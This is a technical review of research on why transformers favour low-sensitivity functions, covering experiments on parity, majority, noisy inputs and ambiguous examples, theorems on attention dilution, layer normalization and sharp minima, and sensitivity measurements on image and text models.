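Bhattamishra and colleagues state that the bias toward low sensitivity does not directly explain why transformers learn sparse functions. The two could be related, but the experiments show only that they occur together. A more direct test would change a transformer's sensitivity bias without changing its attention mechanism, much as Mingard and colleagues changed the bias of a tanh network through σ_w. Bhattamishra and colleagues also do not know why LSTMs overfit.

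### Flipped input bits

In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network trained on noisy inputs would learn the function that gives correct labels for clean strings. They computed each label from a clean string, then flipped each bit of the string independently with probability p. They trained the network only on the noisy strings and the original labels.

They first tested sparse majority with 5 relevant bits out of 20 or 40, and with 3 out of 50. For each task and noise level, they trained 300 transformers and 300 LSTMs on 2,000 examples, each with random initial weights and settings. From each run they kept the version that did best on noisy validation data, which limits overfitting. Both architectures learned the functions reliably without noise. With modest noise, the median transformer was more accurate than the best of the 300 LSTMs and came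 close to the highest possible accuracy.

Many transformers and LSTMs failed to learn the parity of 4 bits among 20, even without noise. With noise, some transformers still learned it, but practically no LSTMs did.

#### Why flipped inputs favour simpler functions

Flipping inputs has a different effect from flipping labels. If each label is wrong with the same probability below 1/2, the target function still predicts the noisy labels better than any other function. With flipped inputs, another function may do better. The best possible prediction for a noisy string z is

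f*(z) = the more probable value of f(X), given that the noisy string is z

where X is the unknown clean string. Suppose that f returns 1 only for the string 111, and that p is 0.25. When the network sees 111, the probability that the clean string was also 111 is 0.75³, or about 42%. The better guess is therefore 0, even for 111, and f* returns 0 for every string. It predicts 87.5% of the labels correctly, compared with 85.5% for f. A network that minimizes its error on the noisy data should thus learn the constant function, which is simpler but wrong.

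Parity and majority of an odd number of bits are exceptions, because for them the function that best fits the noisy data, f*, is also the correct function, f. The tasks on which transformers succeeded were therefore unusually favourable.

For most functions, f* is less sensitive than f. Peters and colleagues prove that if f is a random Boolean function of many bits, the average normalized sensitivity of f* is approximately

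(1/π) · arccos( 2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²) )

| Probability of flipping a bit | Sensitivity of f | Sensitivity of f* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The result holds on average but not for every function. Peters and colleagues found a six-bit function for which f* is more sensitive than f, but they found no such case among several million random functions of five to eight bits.

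#### Failure on random functions

The researchers then trained transformers on 3,200 random functions that depend on at least five of ten input bits, with flip probabilities from 0 to 0.3. The transformers came close to the highest possible accuracy on noisy data and overfitted little. But on clean strings they usually failed unless f* was nearly the same as f, and their accuracy fell as the gap in sensitivity between f and f* grew.

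This does not show that simplicity bias caused the failures. When f* is much less sensitive than f, it usually also predicts the noisy labels better, so we would expect even a network without simplicity bias to learn f* just by minimizing its error. Peters and colleagues acknowledged this problem and designed another experiment to separate the effect of simplicity bias from that of error minimization.

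### The trap and the penalty

For the new experiment, Peters and colleagues needed a target for which f and f* fit the noisy data almost equally well but differ in sensitivity. They searched among functions that depend only on the number of ones, and chose one with 8 relevant bits out of 14 that returns 1 if exactly three or four of those 8 are 1. The flip probability was 0.2.

Applying the definition of f* to this target shows how the trap works. The two functions give the same output except when exactly two relevant bits are 1, where f returns 0 and f* returns 1:

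| Function | Returns 1 for | Accuracy on noisy data | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | three or four ones | 62.0% | 3.5 |
| f* | two, three or four ones | 62.4% | 2.6 |

Of the 10,000 training examples, about 1,090 would contain exactly two ones among the relevant bits. On average, only 39 more of these would have the label 1 than the label 0. This difference has a standard deviation of 33, so the data give only weak evidence for f* over f.

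Transformers moved toward f* and did not learn the target. LSTMs did not learn it either, but they failed by memorizing the training data.

The researchers then changed the transformers' loss to

loss = prediction error − λ · (estimated sensitivity of the network)

Subtracting the sensitivity penalizes functions with low sensitivity. The paper's abstract describes a penalty on high sensitivity, but the formula and explanation in the main text show that the penalty is on low sensitivity. Transformers learned the target with λ = 1, but only a narrow range of λ values worked.

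The success shows that the transformers could represent the target and find it with the same training data. It is also what we would expect if a simplicity bias had kept them from learning the target before. But a reward for sensitivity would push any network from f* toward f, whether or not it had a simplicity bias. The rare functions for which f* is more sensitive than f would allow a sharper test. If transformers favour low sensitivity when the data barely distinguish two functions, they should learn the correct function, f, in those cases without the reward.

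The penalty did not help when f* fitted the data much better than f. The researchers tested this on the majority of 4 bits among 30, counting a tie as 1, with a flip probability of 0.32. The best prediction is then 1 unless all four relevant bits are 0. On this task, transformers usually failed to learn the target even with a penalty, and the gap between the median transformer and the best LSTM almost disappeared.

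### Generalizing from ambiguous examples

The experiments on bit strings mostly compare networks against one correct function. In *What they do when in doubt*, Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020) instead trained networks on so few examples that several rules fitted the examples equally well. They compared LSTMs with and without attention, convolutional networks and transformers, all of which turned an input sequence into an output sequence.

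They measured each network's preference by the share of 100 random starts in which the trained network followed a rule perfectly on new inputs, and by description length, which also registers partial agreement with a rule.

Description length comes from a thought experiment about compression. A sender and a receiver have identical copies of an untrained network, and both know all the inputs. The sender has to transmit the outputs that a rule assigns to them. After the training examples, both train their networks on what the sender has transmitted so far. The sender then encodes the next output, which takes fewer symbols if the network already gives that output a high probability. Both retrain and repeat the procedure. Apart from a constant for the first output, the total cost is

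L = −Σ log p(next output | its input, after training on all earlier outputs)

The unit of description length is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A rule has a short description if the network predicts its outputs early and with confidence. Unlike LZ complexity or sensitivity, this measure depends on the network.

#### Counting, doubling and copying

Three of the tasks show how much the architectures differ. Each percentage in the table is the share of networks that followed the rule perfectly.

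| Training data | LSTM | LSTM with attention | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 a's give 40 b's | 100% count | 99% count | 98% constant | 97% constant |
| 20 a's give 40 b's | 94% double | 98% double | 100% constant | 100% constant |
| aaaabaaaa gives b, and three similar examples | 5% middle symbol | 30% middle symbol | 100% fifth symbol | 69% middle symbol |

"Constant" means that the network gave the same output as in training, whatever the length of the new input. An LSTM could learn to count from one example, while the convolutional networks and transformers repeated the training output.

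The LSTMs' preference depended on the length of the example. They favoured the constant rule when 10 a's gave 10 b's. When 10 a's gave 20 b's, 95% of the LSTMs without attention learned to add ten instead of doubling the input length.

Description length showed preferences that the percentages did not show. After training on 10 a's and 10 b's, none of the LSTMs without attention followed either rule perfectly. But the constant rule had a shorter description length than counting (48.7 nats versus 88.3), so the networks were closer to the constant rule.

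The results on the first two tasks fit those on bit strings. A constant output does not depend on the input, so transformers again followed the less sensitive rule. Sensitivity cannot explain the third task, because copying the middle symbol and copying the fifth symbol each depend on one symbol. The convolutional networks used learned position vectors and the transformers used fixed ones based on sine waves, which may explain some of the difference between them on this task.

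In the fourth task, the networks learned 40 symbols and the word "thrice", which meant repeating a symbol three times. Training paired "thrice" with 36 of the symbols, and the test paired it with the other four. For convolutional networks, the correct rule had a much shorter description than ignoring "thrice" (1.4 nats against 49.9). For transformers, ignoring "thrice" had the much shorter description (6.4 nats against 147.8). A network can therefore be biased toward low sensitivity and still generalize a simple rule poorly.

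#### Dependence on the type of recurrence and on training

Some recurrent networks have different biases from the LSTM. Ishii, Ueda and Miyao (2023), in *Empirical Analysis of the Inductive Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, also trained networks on very few examples. Each network read a sequence of 100 symbols and gave a yes-or-no answer after every symbol, but training covered at most ten of these answers. The researchers then measured the main frequency at which the answers changed. LSTMs and gated recurrent units (GRUs), a related design with fewer gates, tended toward low frequencies, while Elman networks, which have no gates, tended toward higher ones. Adding layers lowered the LSTMs' frequencies further.

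Kharitonov and Chaabouni varied the number of layers, the number of hidden units and the size of the vectors that represent symbols. The preferred rule changed in only 3 of 136 settings. In one of these, larger symbol vectors led transformers to favour the correct rule for "thrice". They did not vary the initial weight scale, so their results don't show whether it affects these preferences as strongly as it affects sensitivity in untrained networks.

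Dropout had a larger effect on the LSTMs. The main experiments randomly switched off half of the units during training. With no dropout, the LSTMs without attention no longer favoured counting after training on 40 a's and 40 b's. The constant rule had a description length of 16.5 nats, compared with 56.2 for counting. Convolutional networks and transformers favoured the constant rule at every dropout rate tested.

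## Why transformers favor low-sensitivity functions

Attention updates each position with a weighted average over the whole input, so a single bit of a long string has little effect unless another part of the network amplifies it. Layer normalization can amplify it, but only with very finely tuned weights. Two papers formalize this observation in theorems about what happens as input length grows without limit. These theorems explain why long inputs make sensitive functions hard for transformers, but they give little information about strings of 40 or 100 bits.

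### How averaging dilutes a single bit

The basic calculation, which appears in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* by Hahn and Rofin, follows one flipped bit through the network. Suppose a transformer reads N bits and an end marker, and gives its answer from the vector at the marker. Before the first layer, each position holds a vector that encodes its bit and its place in the string, so flipping a bit changes only the vector at that position. Attention then adds to the marker's position the sum

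Σ b_m · V · y_m

over all positions m. Here y_m is the vector at position m, V is a table of weights, and the attention weights b_m are positive and add up to 1. If all attention scores lie between −A and A, no attention weight can exceed e^(2A)/N. The flipped bit therefore changes the sum by at most a constant times 1/N. Its new score also shifts the other attention weights, but these shifts add up to only about 1/N as well.

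Adding layers changes the constant factor in this dilution, but the effect of a flipped bit still shrinks as 1/N. After the first layer, the vector at the flipped position has changed by a fixed amount, because the residual connection carries the bit forward, and every other vector has changed by about 1/N. When the next layer averages the vectors, the flipped position contributes about 1/N to the change in the average, and the roughly N other positions together contribute about N · (1/N) · (1/N) = 1/N.

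A transformer can avoid the dilution by giving one position a much higher score than the rest. If the score is higher by a, that position receives a share

e^a / (e^a + N − 1)

of the attention. A share of one half takes a = ln(N − 1), which is 4.6 for 100 bits, 6.5 for 700 and 13.8 for a million. Copying the first bit of a long string therefore requires only moderate scores. But if the weights stay fixed while the string grows, the scores have a maximum, and a long enough string will dilute even the first bit.

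Flipping a bit can also increase the attention its position gets. Hahn and Rofin describe a layer that detects whether a string contains any 1s, with a score of ln N for each 1 and −ln N for each 0. In a string of 100 zeros, every position gets 1% of the attention, but a bit that changes to 1 gets 99%. In a string with 50 ones, each 1 gets 2%, and one more makes little difference. Most strings have many ones, so the layer's average sensitivity is low even though its sensitivity on the all-zero string is as high as possible.

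In *Towards Understanding the Word Sensitivity of Attention Layers*, Bombari and Mondelli (2024) treat high sensitivity as desirable because it reflects a model's ability to register the role of single words in a long context. They also stress the importance of the softmax. But an attention layer can react strongly to a particular change in a particular input and still have low sensitivity on average.

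### How layer normalization can restore the signal

The full formula for layer normalization contains a small constant ε that prevents division by zero. It turns a vector d into

(d − mean of d) / √(variance of d + ε)

If the variance is tiny and ε is zero, the division greatly magnifies small differences.

For example, suppose the vector at the marker is (s/N, −s/N), where N is the string length and s is the answer, either 1 or −1. Its standard deviation is 1/N, so normalization returns (s, −s) and restores the full signal at any length. If a slightly inaccurate bias term adds δ to the first number and −δ to the second, the first number after normalization is the sign of s/N + δ. The bias therefore has to be accurate to within 1/N. With δ = 0.01, the answer is still correct for strings of fewer than 100 bits, but for longer strings it is always 1.

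Longer vectors make this kind of amplification even less likely to occur by chance, because nearly all their entries have to agree. Kövér and colleagues consider a vector of D numbers to which a layer adds random biases between −ρ and ρ. They prove that the probability of a standard deviation below η is at most

(√D · η / ρ)^(D − 1)

For D = 64, ρ = 1 and η = 0.01, this is about 10⁻⁶⁹.

According to Hahn and Rofin, Chiang and Cholak had already built a transformer by hand that uses layer normalization to compute parity at every length. Chiang and Cholak noticed that slightly changing one of its parameters greatly increased the loss, and suggested that SGD could not reach such a solution.

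### Sensitive functions and sharp minima

Hahn and Rofin show that this fragility is unavoidable. They define the blowup of an input as a product over the layers, in which each layer contributes 1 plus the largest factor by which its normalization multiplies any position's vector. For a transformer with H attention heads per layer that computes f, they prove that

C · (average squared blowup) ≥ s(f) / √(N · ln N) − H/N

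where s(f) is the average sensitivity. The constant C grows with the size of the weights, and exponentially with the attention weights of all layers after the first. For parity s(f) is N, so the right side grows roughly as √N. Longer strings then require larger weights, more amplification or both. Majority has an average sensitivity of about √N, and copying the first bit has one of 1, so for these functions the bound demands no increase. The first layer's attention scores do not enter C, which leaves a transformer free to raise them with ln N and pick out a few relevant bits.

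The main theorem concerns sharpness, the effect of a small random change Δ to the weights θ:

sharpness = average of (T(θ + Δ, x) − T(θ, x))²

T is the transformer's output, and the average covers all strings x and all directions of Δ. Suppose the transformer computes a function f with values −1 and 1, and its width D is more than 12 times its number of layers L. (A 32-layer LLaMA model meets this condition, since its width is 4,096 and the threshold is 384.) When N goes to infinity and then the size of Δ goes to zero, the sharpness stays above the limit of s(f)/N minus an error that shrinks exponentially with D.

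For parity, this lower limit is close to 1, the squared error of a model that always outputs 0. So on long enough strings, even a tiny random change makes a parity transformer no better than a model that ignores its input.

The proof follows the example with two numbers. A random change to the biases before each normalization makes a very small variance unlikely, which reduces the blowup and therefore the network's sensitivity. When functions are written as sums of parities, a function with low average sensitivity has little weight on parities of many bits, while a function whose sensitivity is proportional to N has a substantial share of its weight there. The two functions must therefore disagree on many strings.

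The result depends on letting the string length grow before Δ shrinks. At any fixed length, the output varies smoothly with the weights (unless a variance is exactly zero), so the sharpness goes to zero as Δ shrinks. The theorem shows that the minimum becomes arbitrarily narrow as strings grow, but it does not give the width at 40 bits.

The theorem fits the contrast between full and sparse parity in the experiments of Bhattamishra and colleagues. Sparse parity over 4 bits has a sensitivity of 4 at any input length N, so s(f)/N goes to zero as N grows, and the theorem does not require the minimum to be sharp.

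A function's description length would not predict this difficulty. Hahn and Rofin show that parity is equivalent to one majority vote inside another. Suppose we mark each 1 that has fewer 1s after it than up to and including it. The total number of 1s is odd exactly when more than half of them are marked. If there are three 1s, the last two are marked, which is a majority. If there are four, the last two are marked, which is only half. Transformers learn majority and the comparison of positions easily, but have difficulty learning the combination. Each majority contributes a sensitivity of about √N, and combining them multiplies these to give N.

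### Sharpness in trained transformers

To test the theory, Hahn and Rofin trained two-layer transformers of width 128 on four functions, using strings of 4 to 30 bits and ten random starts per length. They then measured sharpness by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the weights:

| Function | Average sensitivity | Increase in sharpness per extra bit |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | N | 0.050 |
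| Majority | about √N | 0.0018 |
| Copy the first bit | 1 | 0.00006 |
| Mean of all bits | 1/N | none detectable |

Parity's sharpness rose about 28 times as fast as majority's and was close to the theoretical limit of 1 by an input length of 30 bits. This evidence is important because the theorem doesn't establish whether the effect appears at such short lengths. The comparison includes only runs that learned their function almost perfectly, and training on parity was not feasible at much greater lengths.

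During training on 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped when the loss fell to zero, and blowup rose suddenly by a small amount. Weight decay then reduced the weights while blowup grew exponentially, as the bound on their combination predicts. Without weight decay, the minimum eventually became flatter, but even after 100,000 steps it was much sharper than the minima for less sensitive functions.

Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 outputs of random ten-bit functions to see how they would fill in the rest. The learned functions were less sensitive than the originals, especially with fewer examples. They then trained new transformers on all 1,024 outputs of either the original or the learned function, and those trained on the learned functions reached flatter minima. This is consistent with a preference for flat minima, but it does not show that flatness caused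 the transformers to learn these functions, since the functions were also less sensitive.

Transformers can learn parity if they write down intermediate results. At each step, the network only has to combine one new bit with the parity so far, so each step's sensitivity does not grow with N. With this method, sharpness stayed low in Hahn and Rofin's experiments even at around 300 bits. But this training also gives the network the correct answer to every step, which would make parity easier to learn even if sharpness didn't matter.

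### Almost every random transformer has insensitive strings

Kövér and colleagues ask how much of the space of possible weights can produce sensitive functions. They require the transformer's output to be at least ξ when the answer is 1 and at most −ξ when it is 0, where ξ is a fixed margin. If flipping an input bit changes the answer, it must therefore change the output by at least 2ξ.

With a positive ε, normalization can magnify a signal by at most 1/√ε per layer. Flipping one input bit then changes the output by at most K/N, where N is the input length and K depends on ε, the architecture and the permitted range of the weights. Once N exceeds K/(2ξ), where ξ is the margin, no flip can change the answer. So no transformer with fixed weights recognizes a non-constant Boolean function with a fixed margin at every length.

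This limit can be very far away. For a two-layer transformer with ε = 10⁻⁵, a common setting, the blowup can reach about 100,000. The bound on a flip's effect multiplies the string's blowups before and after the flip, so K can include a factor of about 10¹⁰. The result also depends on the margin, because without one a transformer could give correct answers with outputs ever closer to zero.

With ε at zero, the amplification has no upper limit. Kövér and colleagues prove that almost every transformer with weights drawn uniformly from a fixed range still has at least

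N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

strings of sensitivity zero once N is large enough. Parity has no such strings, so a random transformer has probability zero of computing it at every length. The same holds for sparse parity and for FIRST, the function that copies the first bit, because every string has at least one bit whose flip changes the answer.

The theorem applies only when N is very large, which is a serious limitation. With D = 512 and L = 2, the exponent is 511/4 − 5 = 122.75. For strings of 100 bits, the formula gives about 10²⁴⁵ strings of sensitivity zero, but only 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) strings exist. The bound drops below 2^N only at N = 1,265, so the theorem cannot apply to shorter inputs. The proof does not give a minimum length, so the inputs may need to be much longer than this.

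| Width D | Layers L | Exponent | Length from which the bound is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2 | 10.75 | 65 |
| 512 | 2 | 122.75 | 1,265 |
| 4,096 | 32 | 58.98 | 535 |

Kövér and colleagues found that transformers learn FIRST perfectly from strings of 100 bits. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns one set of weights that has to work at every length. The experiments train a network for a single length, where it needs only moderate attention scores to pick out the first bit.

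The theorem also groups together functions that differ greatly in how well transformers learn them in practice. It excludes full parity, which transformers do not learn on 40 bits, and also sparse parity and FIRST, which they learn at similar or greater lengths. Hahn and Rofin's theorem separates these cases better because it depends on how average sensitivity grows with N.

#### Bias or mere counting

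Most Boolean functions have insensitive strings, but this alone cannot explain the result for random transformers. Kövér and colleagues compare the transformers with a Boolean function chosen uniformly at random. In such a function, a given string has sensitivity zero if all N of its neighbours have the same output as the string itself, which has probability 2^−N. There are 2^N strings, so the expected number with sensitivity zero is exactly 1, and the probability of at least one is about 1 − 1/e, or 0.63. A random transformer has such strings with probability 1 on long enough inputs, and their number grows with N. The comparison slightly favours the transformers, because the proof ignores output changes smaller than 2ξ, which could still alter an answer read from the output's sign.

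#### Weight scale

Kövér and colleagues found near-zero sensitivities in untrained transformers with all four ways of drawing the weights: uniformly between −1 and 1, from a standard normal distribution, and from the uniform and normal versions of Glorot initialization. The transformers had two to six layers and read strings of 100 bits. These experiments used a small positive ε and fairly short strings, so they show the same tendency as the theorems but do not test them directly.

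For normally distributed weights, the proof covers only a very small scale, with a variance of 1/(20M) for a transformer with M parameters. With D = 512, two layers and one attention head per layer, the standard deviation is about 0.00014, roughly 1/300 of the Glorot value. The researchers believe the result also holds for Glorot initialization.

Larger weights also loosen the bounds, because the constants grow exponentially with the attention weights. Averaging alone therefore does not explain why Bhattamishra and colleagues found transformers so much less sensitive than LSTMs when the weights were large. At large weights, the concentration of attention on one position may matter more.

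#### The conjecture about majority

Flipping one bit changes the majority only when the vote is nearly tied, so an exponential number of strings have sensitivity zero. The theorem therefore does not exclude majority. Kövér and colleagues trained transformers that computed majority perfectly on 100 bits, but those trained on parity never reached the right sensitivities. They conjecture that a random transformer has a positive probability of recognizing majority with a fixed margin.

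A lemma in the same paper seems to rule this out for transformers that are wide relative to their depth, if they have to recognize majority at every length. Under the lemma, for any given string of length N, the probability that some single-bit flip moves a random transformer's output by 2ξ or more falls at least as fast as roughly N^(2 − (D − 1)/(2L)), or about N^(−126) for D = 512 and L = 2. But recognizing majority requires such a flip to exist for about 1.6/√N of all strings of odd length N. If a fixed share of random transformers recognized majority, the probability could therefore fall no faster than 1/√N.

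The success at 100 bits suggests that majority is accessible at that length, but it may not stay accessible for longer strings. In the example with two numbers, a small error in a bias moves the threshold slightly away from one half. If the string is long enough, some close votes fall between one half and the shifted threshold and are misclassified.

The lemma also implies a stronger result than the theorem. If each string is almost certain to be insensitive, then almost every random transformer eventually has sensitivity zero on at least half of all strings. The number of these strings would then grow exponentially with string length, which Kövér and colleagues suspected from their experiments but left as an open question.

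### A weaker result for linear attention

Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, use the kernels that describe very wide networks to study linear attention, which replaces the softmax with a simple rescaling of the scores. They prove that both the kernel of the untrained network and the neural tangent kernel have the same weak spectral simplicity bias that Yang and Salman proved for MLPs. Among parities of even degree, and separately among those of odd degree, the eigenvalue never rises with the degree, though it may stay the same. The result does not compare even degrees with odd ones, so it would allow the parity of 39 bits to have a larger eigenvalue than the constant function.

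MLPs obey the same ordering, so the ordering cannot explain why transformers would be less sensitive than other networks. Linear attention also lacks the mechanism behind the other theorems, because without the softmax the attention weights need not be positive or add up to 1.

### From random weights to trained transformers

Kövér and colleagues connect their theorem to training with Bayes' rule, under which a function with zero probability before training still has zero probability afterwards. They acknowledge that training is not exactly Bayesian.

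Even for a Bayesian learner, the argument works only if the function has to be correct at every length. At a single length there are finitely many strings, so if one setting of the weights computes a function with more than the required margin, all sufficiently similar settings compute it too. As long as no variance is zero, the function then has a positive, though perhaps tiny, probability. Predicting what a transformer can learn from 40-bit strings would require an estimate of that probability, which the theorem does not give.

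Gradient descent can also reach solutions that random sampling would never hit. For example, the best weights in ordinary linear regression are usually a single point, which has probability zero under any continuous distribution, but gradient descent easily approaches it.

Gradient descent should also favour low-sensitivity functions if it tends to find flat minima. Hahn and Rofin make this conditional argument, but note that their theorems describe the loss landscape, not how training moves through it. The theorems also cover only transformers in which every position can attend to every other, not those like GPT-2, in which a position cannot attend to later ones.

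Vasudeva and colleagues found that lowering the sensitivity of a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 photographs also led to flatter minima. They lowered sensitivity by adding a penalty for changes in the output when noise corrupted one patch of the image. Random changes to the trained network's weights then moved its output by 9.0 on average, compared with 39.2 without the penalty, and changed 40% of its predictions instead of 53%. The second measure is better evidence, because making all the outputs smaller would also reduce the first. The experiment did not test whether a preference for flat minima lowers sensitivity, which the argument about training requires.

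The transformers trained on 25-bit parity reached a sharp minimum and stayed there, which suggests that sharpness alone does not prevent learning. The main obstacle may be finding the minimum. If a transformer starts with a low-sensitivity function, its output has almost no correlation with parity, so the gradient may give little information about how to change the weights. One could separate the two explanations by adding noise of various sizes to the weights of a trained parity transformer and resuming training. If it recovered only from very small changes, and the largest change it could recover from shrank as strings grew longer, the narrowness of the minimum would be a large part of the problem.

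## Attention, convolution and recurrence on images and text

Transformers also tend to be less sensitive to noise than other architectures on images and text, at least when the noise corrupts one small part of the input at a time. If weaker noise covers the whole input, the gap remains but can be much smaller. Architecture matters less when one feature of the data is far easier to learn than the rest. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found that fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied only on the easiest feature of such data.

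### Measuring sensitivity without bits

A bit can only flip, but a pixel or a word can change by any amount. Vasudeva and colleagues therefore corrupt inputs with random noise. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token, so for images they corrupt one patch at a time. For text they corrupt one embedding, the vector that represents a word or piece of a word. The procedure has four steps:

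1. Record the network's prediction for a training example.
2. Add Gaussian noise to one patch or embedding and leave the rest alone.
3. Check whether the prediction changes.
4. Repeat this for every patch or embedding, and average over the training examples.

The result is the share of single-token corruptions that change the prediction. It corresponds to the normalized sensitivity of a Boolean function, with noise in place of a bit flip. Sensitivity is measured on training examples to find out what kind of function the network fits to its data, whether or not that function generalizes.

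They add noise to a word's embedding instead of replacing the word with a random one, which could be very different from the original. But the noise in their text experiments is large enough to come close to deleting the word. They rescale each embedding to a variance of 1 and then add noise with a variance of 15, so noise makes up about 94% of the corrupted embedding's variance. A noise variance of 4 led to similar conclusions.

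### A choice between two rules

On bit strings, functions that depend on only a few bits usually also have low sensitivity, so it is hard to tell which property transformers prefer. Vasudeva and colleagues separated the two properties using artificial sentences. Each sentence has a positive or negative label and contains two clues, either of which is enough to predict the label. One clue is a marker word, with a single marker for each label. The other is whether positive or negative words, drawn from a larger set, are in the majority. They measured sensitivity by replacing words at random.

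| | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the marker word | 3 | 1 |
| Words for and against the correct label | 3 and 2 | 12 and 5 |
| Sensitivity of the marker rule | 0 | 0.0339 |
| Sensitivity of the majority rule | 0.2878 | 0 |
| Rule that the attention model learned | marker | majority |

In the first dataset, replacing one word can overturn the majority of three to two but leaves at least two of the three markers in place. In the second dataset, one replacement can remove the only marker, but the lead of seven is too large for it to overturn.

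A model with a single attention layer learned the less sensitive rule on both datasets. The researchers tested this by giving each test sentence the marker of the opposite label. Accuracy fell to 0 on the first dataset, where the model had relied on the marker, and stayed high on the second, where it had not. The model could have relied on the marker both times, so a preference for using few words does not explain which rule it learned.

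It is less clear that attention explains it, because the less sensitive clue also gives a stronger training signal. Consider a linear classifier that only counts words and starts with all its weights at zero. After one gradient step, the marker contributes

k² · m / D²

times as much to the output as the majority does. Here k is the number of markers, D is the lead of the majority, and m is the number of different majority words for each label (16 in the first dataset and 20 in the second). The ratio is 144 in the first dataset and about 0.4 in the second, so this classifier would start out towards the same rules as the attention model. Running the test on other architectures would show whether attention has any special preference here.

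### Images

For real images, Vasudeva and colleagues compared vision transformers with several other architectures:

| Dataset | Vision transformers | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-simple 0.0014, ViT-small 0.0050 | ResNet-18 0.0827, ConvMixer 0.0829, DenseNet-121 0.3673 |
| SVHN | ViT-small 0.0147 | ResNet-18 0.0516 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ViT-small 0.0098 | convolutional network 0.0453, MLPs 0.0505 and 0.0559 |
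| ImageNet | ViT-L/16 0.0191 | ConvNeXt 0.0342 |

ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 are convolutional networks with 18 and 121 layers. ViT-small had 8 layers and 32 attention heads, and the convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST had three hidden layers. One MLP used a logistic activation, and the other used leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for negative inputs. The two ImageNet networks are large models pretrained by other researchers.

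A network that gives every image the same answer has a sensitivity of zero, so comparing sensitivity makes sense only for networks that have learned the task about equally well. All five networks on CIFAR-10 reached similar training accuracy, and the two on ImageNet had comparable accuracy.

ConvMixer is a control that cuts the image into patches, as a vision transformer does, but processes them with convolutions instead of attention. Its sensitivity was almost the same as ResNet-18's, so using patches is not enough to make a network insensitive.

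This suggests that attention makes transformers less sensitive, but layer normalization could also be the cause. Vision transformers rescale the vector at each position, which limits how strongly a very noisy patch can affect the others. ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 and ConvMixer use batch normalization, which rescales by fixed amounts after training and so doesn't limit the effect of large noise in this way. This would be consistent with the gap between architectures widening on CIFAR-10 as the noise grew. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with layer normalization, came closest to its transformer counterpart, with a sensitivity 1.8 times as high. But that comparison also used a different dataset and models of a different size, so it is only weak evidence. Replacing batch normalization with layer normalization in ConvMixer would test the explanation directly.

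Sensitivity also varies too much among convolutional networks for them to have one typical value. DenseNet-121 was more than four times as sensitive as ResNet-18 on the same images, a larger ratio than the one between ConvNeXt and the transformer on ImageNet. For ViT-small, changing the number of layers or heads made little difference to sensitivity, and training with Adam instead of SGD raised it only slightly.

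### Text

The text experiments compared LSTMs with RoBERTa, a transformer that processes a whole text at once. Both had the same number of layers and were trained from random weights. The MRPC task is to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases, and the QQP task is to decide whether two questions have the same meaning. Vasudeva and colleagues also tested a version of RoBERTa with ReLU instead of softmax, to bring it closer to the linear attention in their theorem.

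| Dataset | LSTM | RoBERTa, softmax | RoBERTa, ReLU attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 0.15 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| QQP | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The LSTMs were more sensitive even before training. GPT-2 and RoBERTa models of other depths led to similar conclusions.

The near-zero values on MRPC should be read with some caution, because about two thirds of its sentence pairs are paraphrases. A network that always answers "yes" is therefore right about two thirds of the time and has a sensitivity of zero. The smaller gap on QQP is probably a better guide to the size of the effect.

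Vasudeva and colleagues suggest that ReLU attention is less sensitive than softmax attention because softmax concentrates attention on a few words, so the prediction depends more on each one. This fits the earlier argument that averaging dilutes the effect of a single token. The ReLU result also shows that low sensitivity does not require softmax, although the theorems about dilution rely on it.

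The LSTMs were more sensitive to corrupted words near the end of the text, because the influence of early words has more steps in which to fade. RoBERTa was about equally sensitive at all positions except the special marker at the start of the text, which it uses to collect information from the whole text. Corrupting that marker changed the prediction more often, especially with the softmax.

Bhattamishra and colleagues, by contrast, found no such gap on film reviews. The tasks may explain the difference, because a single word such as "terrible" can be enough to identify a review's sentiment, whereas judging a paraphrase requires comparing many words. Using the same kind of noise on both sets of tasks would help show whether this explanation is right.

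### Noise in one place or everywhere

Vasudeva and colleagues also added noise to the whole input. They reduced the noise variance to 0.025 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for QQP to keep the transformers' sensitivity at a similar level.

| Network and dataset | Noise in one token | Noise everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.0827 | 0.0172 |
| ViT-small, CIFAR-10 | 0.0050 | 0.0082 |
| LSTM, QQP | 0.09 | 0.11 |
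| RoBERTa, QQP | 0.03 | 0.05 |

On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network was about 17 times as sensitive as the transformer to noise in one patch, but only twice as sensitive to noise across the whole image. On QQP, the corresponding sensitivity ratio fell from 3 to 2.2.

On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 seems to react mainly to noise that is strong in one place, and the total amount of noise does not explain the change. If the patches measure 4 × 4 pixels, a common choice for images of this size, each image has 64 of them. Noise with a variance of 0.025 in every patch then adds up to 1.6 times as much as noise with a variance of 1 in a single patch. Yet ResNet-18 changed its prediction only about a fifth as often when the noise was spread across all patches.

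Vasudeva and colleagues conclude that noise in one token gives the better measure because it separates transformers from other architectures more clearly. That is a good reason to use it to tell architectures apart, but not to decide which one computes simpler functions, since a measure could separate two architectures perfectly and still have little to do with simplicity.

Noise in a single patch and noise in every patch test different properties. If a network classifies an image by a vote among 64 patches and the margin is wide, corrupting one patch will not change its answer, but shifting every patch slightly in the same unfavourable direction may. Low sensitivity to single tokens therefore mostly means that no single part of the input decides the outcome. Transformers were much simpler in this sense on CIFAR-10. They were also less sensitive to noise across the whole input, but only by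 a factor of about two in each of two comparisons. Neither measurement establishes whether their functions have a lower Fourier complexity or a shorter description.

### Corrupted images and delayed generalization

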